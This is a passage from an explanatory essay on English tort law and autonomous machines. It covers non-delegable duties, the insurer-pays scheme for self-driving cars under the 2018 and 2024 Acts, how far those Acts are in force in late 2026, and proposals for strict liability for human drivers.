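The legal effect of calling the forklift an instrument determines how much the disagreement matters to the worker. If the company is liable only for using the forklift carelessly, she still has to prove that it chose, maintained or monitored the forklift badly. If everything the forklift does counts as the company's own act, a court could treat the forklift's bad driving as the company's, and she would be about as well off as under Morgan's proposal. English negligence law normally takes the first approach; for example,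 a driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail is not negligent just because the car hits somebody.

Huberman defends the opposite view. He starts from corrective justice, the theory that tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the harm they have done to particular people. On this theory, harm from a machine's unpredictable behaviour is hard to distinguish from harm from a natural event, such as a lightning strike. If no designer or user acted wrongly, the victim has no one to hold responsible.

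Huberman thinks this conclusion misses what is distinctive about autonomous machines. They pursue goals people have given them, but choose how to do so. He would therefore treat them as "pure legal agents", which can act wrongly on someone's behalf without being legal persons. Whoever deployed the machine would be liable for tortious harm it caused in the course of its deployment.

Huberman's approach leads to almost the same result as Morgan's proposal without relying on the effect of liability on business decisions. It would apply to individuals as well as companies, so it could also help the neighbour injured by the robot mower. But courts would have to accept that something without legal duties can act wrongly. Morgan's proposal is easier to adopt in this respect, because Parliament can make a company pay for a machine's conduct without deciding what kind of thing the machine is.

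Neither of them would make users pay for all the harm their machines cause. In 2024 the British Columbia Law Institute, a Canadian law reform body, also rejected strict liability as the sole answer to harm from AI. This supports avoiding the £100,000 rule in the example, but it does not support Morgan's particular alternative.

### How far non-delegable duties already help

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce agrees with Morgan about vicarious liability, but thinks some users of AI will be liable under a "non-delegable duty". A party with such a duty must see that care is taken, and remains liable after giving the task to someone else. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce added to its final statement that these parties are likely to be liable if AI causes the harm they had to protect against, even if they were not negligent in allowing the AI to be used.

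The Taskforce's main example is an NHS trust that uses an outside developer's diagnostic tool. Mandagere explains that the trust could not avoid liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has undertaken to provide. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

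If the Taskforce is right, a patient whose doctor reasonably relied on bad advice from an AI tool could sue the trust instead of having to pursue the tool's developer.

Non-delegable duties help less consistently outside hospitals. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) notes that these duties are rare, although they can also arise in schools, prisons and care homes. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor, and the Supreme Court held that the council could owe her a non-delegable duty. The court stressed that such duties protect people who are especially vulnerable or dependent, and who are already in the defendant's care or have a similar relationship with it.

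*Woodland* also concerned negligence by the contractor. If a hospital uses a tool that a developer designed carelessly, the comparison is close. If the developer took reasonable care and the tool still made a mistake, there is no negligent contractor. A court could decide that the hospital failed to ensure that care was taken, because a careful doctor would not have made that mistake. It could also decide that everyone took care and that the patient has no claim. The second result would leave the gap open in the case that most concerns Morgan.

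Employees have some protection too, because an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is non-delegable. The Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 also makes employers liable for injuries from defective work equipment if the defect was someone else's fault. If the company employed the worker, she could rely on both rules, but the 1969 Act would not help if nobody was at fault. Other people hit by machines often have neither protection.

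| Victim | Does the user owe a non-delegable duty? | Would Morgan's proposal apply? |
|---|---|---|
| NHS patient harmed by a diagnostic tool | Yes | Depends on whether "commercial" includes the NHS |
| Warehouse employee hit by her employer's forklift | Yes, to provide a safe system of work | Yes |
| Visiting delivery driver hit by the same forklift | Usually not | Yes |
| Shopper hit by a supermarket's cleaning robot | Usually not | Yes |
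| Neighbour injured by a homeowner's robot mower | Usually not | No |

Lim and Morgan report that Morgan found that non-delegable duties do not adequately close the liability gap. The limits of *Woodland* support his conclusion. The Taskforce can reply that other users will often be liable anyway. Freshfields quote its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But the Taskforce was discussing causation, so a victim would normally have to prove carelessness first. Freshfields also quote the Taskforce as accepting that, without fault or a claim under the 1987 Act, "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

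According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further. But Whittaker notes that the Taskforce's statement does not propose reforms.

Non-delegable duties don't cover everyone an autonomous system might injure. If an autonomous forklift hits a warehouse employee and a visiting delivery driver, the employee may be able to rely on her employer's non-delegable duty, but the delivery driver has to prove that somebody was careless or that the forklift was defective. If a careless employee had been driving the forklift, both could have sued the company.

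## Automated vehicles and the insurer-pays scheme

Parliament has already closed much of the liability gap for self-driving cars. When one injures someone on a British road, the car's insurer has to pay, even if nobody was careless. The worker hit by the forklift could not use this scheme because it covers only roads and other public places.

### How motor claims work now

Someone hit by an ordinary car claims in negligence and must prove that the driver was careless. Courts make this fairly easy by expecting every driver to be skilled, experienced and careful. James Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* (2024), a chapter of Lim and Morgan's handbook, explains that judges demand far more care than most drivers take, partly because they know an insurer will pay. Drivers have had to insure against injuring other people since 1930. Goudkamp quotes an Australian law reform body's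 1984 observation that few drivers would be liable if courts strictly applied the standard of an ordinary, reasonable road user.

Insurance also makes compensation easier to collect. The victim can claim directly from the driver's insurer, which may have to pay even if the driver had no permission to use the car. If the driver was uninsured or drove off, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which the insurance industry funds, pays instead.

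All this still depends on a driver having been careless. As Morgan notes, a collision does not by itself prove that anyone was at fault. When a car has no driver, the insurance has no driver's liability to cover, even if the car drove badly.

The government considered making injured people claim from their own insurers, whatever kind of vehicle had hit them, but decided that this would be too disruptive and costly. Its narrower solution, Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (the 2018 Act), came into force in April 2021 and gives people a claim against the insurer of a vehicle that was driving itself.

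### A claim under the 2018 Act

Suppose an automated car is driving itself when it hits a pedestrian who was looking at her phone. She suffers £200,000 of loss, and a court decides that she was 25% at fault. Under section 2, the insurer must pay her £150,000. She has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that it drove badly or that its software was defective.

She would also have received £150,000 if a careless human driver had hit her, but nothing if the driver had been careful.

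Section 2 covers death, injury and property damage, with a limit of £1.2 million on property claims from any one accident. It also lets the person in the driving seat claim like any passenger if the car was driving itself, whereas the driver of an ordinary car cannot claim on their own liability insurance.

The 25% reduction comes from section 3, which is much harder to apply than the example suggests. A court normally reduces compensation by comparing the claimant's carelessness with the defendant's, but here the defendant is an insurer that did nothing wrong. The 2018 Act therefore treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault, but requires the court to apply whatever reduction the pedestrian would face if she sued somebody else, without specifying who that is.

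Goudkamp calls these provisions "nothing short of an embarrassment". He suggests that the other person might be an imaginary human who drove exactly as the car did. But if the car drove perfectly, the imaginary driver was not careless either, so the court has nothing to weigh against the pedestrian's own mistake and might reduce her compensation by far more than 25%. Morgan sees a similar risk that section 3 will bring human standards of driving back into a scheme meant to work without them.

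In their 2022 joint report on automated vehicles, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission accepted that section 3 was complex. They did not think changing it was a priority, because nobody had experience of how it would work in real cases and most insurers had told them it was good enough. Goudkamp would have preferred Parliament to abolish the reduction for these claims, or to base it only on how careless the victim was. His second option looks better than waiting, since it avoids the imaginary driver and still gives pedestrians a reason to take care. For now, the first claimants will have to go to court to find out what the section means.

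A stricter rule applies to the person in charge of the car, who gets nothing if the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate. Someone who switched on a system meant for motorways in a crowded village street might lose their claim, but anyone else who was hurt could still recover.

Under section 4, an insurer can refuse to pay an insured person who made prohibited changes to the car's software, or who failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer still has to pay an injured pedestrian, but the policy can allow it to recover the money from the person responsible. Morgan thinks the rule on updates is too harsh because it treats an owner whose garage has no mobile signal much like one who deliberately blocks updates. It may also be especially hard on disabled people who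 depend on these cars and do not understand the software. He would reduce an insured person's compensation according to how careless they were.

### When a car is "driving itself"

The insurer is liable under section 2 only if the government has put the vehicle on an official list and the vehicle was "driving itself", meaning it was operating in a mode in which nobody was controlling it or needed to monitor it.

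Engineers usually describe automation with six levels drawn up by SAE International, a standards body:

- At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives, perhaps with help from features such as cruise control.
- At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions but may ask a human to take over.
- At Level 4, the car drives itself in some conditions and can cope if nobody takes over.
- At Level 5, the car can drive itself anywhere.

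The 2018 Act does not use these levels, but Morgan thinks it covers only Levels 4 and 5, as the government said when Parliament debated the bill. On his view, someone injured by a Level 3 car might have to sue the manufacturer if the human had not been careless. He reasons that a human has to monitor a Level 3 system. This is debatable, because the human has to be ready to respond to a request to take over but does not have to watch the road until then. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes one such motorway system as performing the driving task "instead of the driver".

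The scheme clearly excludes cars that a human has to monitor. Goudkamp imagines one of these cars hitting a pedestrian because its technology failed, when the driver was watching properly but could not have prevented the collision. The pedestrian has no claim under the 2018 Act because the car needed monitoring, and no claim against the driver because the driver did nothing wrong.

Under the Act, the owner of an uninsured automated vehicle is liable only if the vehicle is exempt from compulsory insurance, as some vehicles belonging to public bodies and the Crown are. Morgan and Goudkamp both say, more broadly, that the owner is liable if an automated vehicle has no insurance. If a private owner lets the policy lapse, section 2 gives the victim no claim against anyone. When Morgan and Goudkamp wrote their chapters, the Motor Insurers' Bureau had not yet agreed to cover these accidents.

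### Recovering the money from the manufacturer

After paying the pedestrian £150,000, the insurer can try to recover the money from anyone else who was liable to her. Lawyers usually call this a subrogated claim. Section 5 gives the insurer only the rights she would have had. To recover from the manufacturer, the insurer must prove that the manufacturer was careless or that the car was defective, as she would have had to. If nobody was careless and the car was not defective, the insurer bears the whole £150,000.

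Insurers are still better placed to bring these claims than injured people are. Suppose expert evidence would cost £200,000. The pedestrian could not justify spending that on her claim alone. An insurer that had paid 30 people £150,000 each because of what looked like the same fault would have £4.5 million at stake, so it might bring a test case. It would also know which models kept crashing.

This is why Morgan thinks the 2018 Act turns insurers into indirect regulators of automated vehicles. They can sue manufacturers, charge more to insure dangerous models, or refuse to insure them. The last two methods look more reliable, because an insurer can raise its prices without proving in court why the cars crash.

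Several things could weaken insurers in this role. Some will have business relationships with manufacturers that they do not want to spoil. Manufacturers may also set up their own insurers and keep crash data from competitors, although Morgan points out that other insurers could then refuse to cover their cars. He considers the weakness of the claims a bigger obstacle, and expects insurers to bear most of the cost unless Parliament reforms product liability.

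Goudkamp suspects that insurers will mostly sue the drivers of other vehicles, because another British insurer will pay if they win. If he is right, insurers will do little to make manufacturers improve their software, and British motorists will pay through their premiums for accidents that an overseas manufacturer may have caused.

### What the 2024 Act changes

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (the 2024 Act) replaces the official list with a system for authorising vehicles, as the two Law Commissions recommended. A vehicle passes the new self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it, or monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. In judging safety, the government must apply a Statement of Safety Principles, intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

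Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer. This company has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. If nobody in the vehicle needs to be ready to take over, the 2024 Act also provides for a licensed operator to deal with problems during the journey.

These regulatory responsibilities do not make either company liable to an injured pedestrian. A public register will name the self-driving entity, which should help an insurer work out whom to sue. But the insurer will still have to prove negligence or a defect. The manufacturer may argue that a car which met the government's safety standard was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

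Criminal liability is separate. Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", who sits where they could take control but is not driving. If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence. They remain responsible for some things, such as unpaid tolls and where they leave the car. They also lose their immunity if the car signals them to take over and they do not do so in the time allowed, unless the car then fails to deal with the situation as its authorisation requires.

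Suppose the user-in-charge falls asleep, misses the request, and the car hits a cyclist while its self-driving feature is still on. The police might be able to prosecute the user-in-charge, and the government might suspend the car's authorisation. The cyclist would still claim from the insurer, because under the amended scheme that claim depends on whether the feature was on. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that the government will be able to issue "redress notices" to the companies it regulates, but insurers will remain the main source of compensation.

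Morgan wrote his chapter while the 2024 Act was still a bill. He reported that the bill would abolish the list, insert the word "authorised" in several places and otherwise leave the 2018 Act unchanged. Schedule 2 of the 2024 Act makes further changes, and some of his criticisms will no longer apply once it is in force.

| Morgan's point | Position once the 2024 Act is fully in force |
|---|---|
| The government has too much discretion over which vehicles to list | Vehicles must pass a statutory test, with published safety principles |
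| Level 3 vehicles probably fall outside the scheme | The scheme covers them if they pass the test |
| People may dispute who was driving during a handover | Each authorisation must specify how the feature turns on and off |
| A car that parks itself dangerously is probably not "driving itself" | Still doubtful, because the car must be "travelling" |
| The law does not require cars to record or share crash data | The government can require both, including sharing with insurers |
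| The owner of an uninsured vehicle may be unable to pay, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau has not agreed to step in | The 2024 Act does not deal with this |
| Insurers inherit weak claims against manufacturers | No change |

The change for Level 3 matters most to victims. The 2024 Act expressly allows for cars that ask a human to take over, as long as they give the person enough time and deal safely with the situation if nobody responds. A Level 3 car that can do this should therefore qualify, but not one that hands over control half a second before a crash.

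The rules on data are less certain than the table might suggest, because the 2024 Act lets the government demand data but does not oblige it to. The Law Commissions had recommended that vehicles record when self-driving was switched on and off and when they detected a collision. An insurer would need at least this information to know whether section 2 applied. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to pass on, without authority, information obtained under its rules, so insurers will need regulations that give them access.

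One amendment may weaken victims' rights. At present, the vehicle must be insured at the time of the accident, but the new wording also requires an insured person to be using it. If a thief stole an authorised car and set it to drive itself, its insurer might argue that section 2 did not apply.

### What is in force in December 2026

Very little of this has taken effect. The government intends to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, according to its guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). Until then, the official list and the original wording of the 2018 Act apply, and users-in-charge do not have their immunity.

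Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the government published a draft Statement of Safety Principles on 17 June 2026 and consulted on it until 9 September. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the 2024 Act until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement. The draft covers matters such as obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the trade body for transport technology, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions and objective ways to measure safety. Without them, it will be hard to judge whether a car drives as well as a careful human.

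Some parts of the 2024 Act came into force early. Since January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software. Since 15 May, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in automated vehicles. From 7 January 2027, they will not be able to market a car to the public as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it.

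Companies can also apply to a pilot scheme to run vehicles with no safety driver. The government's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), requires them to get their vehicles listed under the 2018 Act and to have insurance that covers liability under section 2. Anyone hit by one of these vehicles could therefore claim from its insurer without proving fault. The vehicles must also record safety data, and operators must report incidents such as collisions within 24 hours of learning about them.

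This protection does not yet cover the self-driving taxis already on London's streets. Uber and Wayve, which was one of AR-TAS's partners, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026. Transport for London (TfL) approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). TfL licensed them as ordinary private hire vehicles (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Each has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the car. No company had then completed even the first stage of getting a permit to run driverless taxis in London. The cars still had drivers at the start of November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*).

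These cars are not "driving themselves" under the 2018 Act because a human has to monitor them. If one swerves into a cyclist and the driver should have stopped it, the cyclist can claim from the driver's insurer in the usual way. If it swerves too suddenly for anyone to react, the cyclist is in the position of Goudkamp's pedestrian and has to sue the companies behind the technology. The cyclist would have a better claim if the car were a taxi with nobody in the driving seat.

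It may be a while before London has a permitted automated vehicle service. TfL would have to consent to any permit, and in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced by operators' safety claims. These rest on studies of American cities, which may not be a good guide to London's more complicated roads.

### Strict liability for human drivers too

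Morgan and Goudkamp both object that the 2018 Act treats people hit by automated cars better than other road victims. The pedestrian gets £150,000 if an automated car hits her and nothing if a careful human driver does, although she had no say in which kind of car it was. A bystander who suffers psychiatric harm after seeing a stranger run over normally has no claim against the driver, but the Act does not seem to rule one out if the car was driving itself. People hit by automated cars are worse off in one small respect, because they have only three years to claim for damaged property instead of the usual six.

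Both authors doubt that Parliament realised it was giving these victims an advantage. Morgan argues that this advantage breaches tech-impartiality, because the law discourages people from using automated cars even when the cars are no more dangerous than human drivers.

The effect on deterrence may be quite small. Suppose 1,000 human-driven cars and 1,000 automated cars cause 100 equally serious accidents per group each year. If courts found the human driver careless in 90 of them, insurers would pay for 90 accidents in the human-driven group and all 100 in the automated group. The automated cars would cost no more to insure if they caused 10% fewer accidents. Because courts already expect so much of human drivers, strict liability adds less to insurers' costs on the roads than it would in a warehouse. The unfairness to people hit in the other ten human-driven accidents is harder to dismiss,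 since they may have lifelong injuries and no compensation.

Morgan suggests that Parliament consider removing the difference by making human drivers strictly liable too, as several other countries do. The pedestrian would then receive £150,000 whichever car hit her. Insurers would have no reason to argue about who was driving, and victims of hit-and-run accidents would not need to know whether the car that fled was automated. Courts could also stop calling drivers negligent for mistakes that almost anyone would make. Human drivers would probably pay higher premiums, since their insurers would cover more accidents.

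The alternative is to wait for automated cars to replace all other cars, but Goudkamp expects that to take decades. He also points out that road victims already do better than most other people who are injured or fall ill. Strict liability for all drivers would treat road victims alike, but it would increase their advantage over people hurt elsewhere, such as the worker hit by the forklift.
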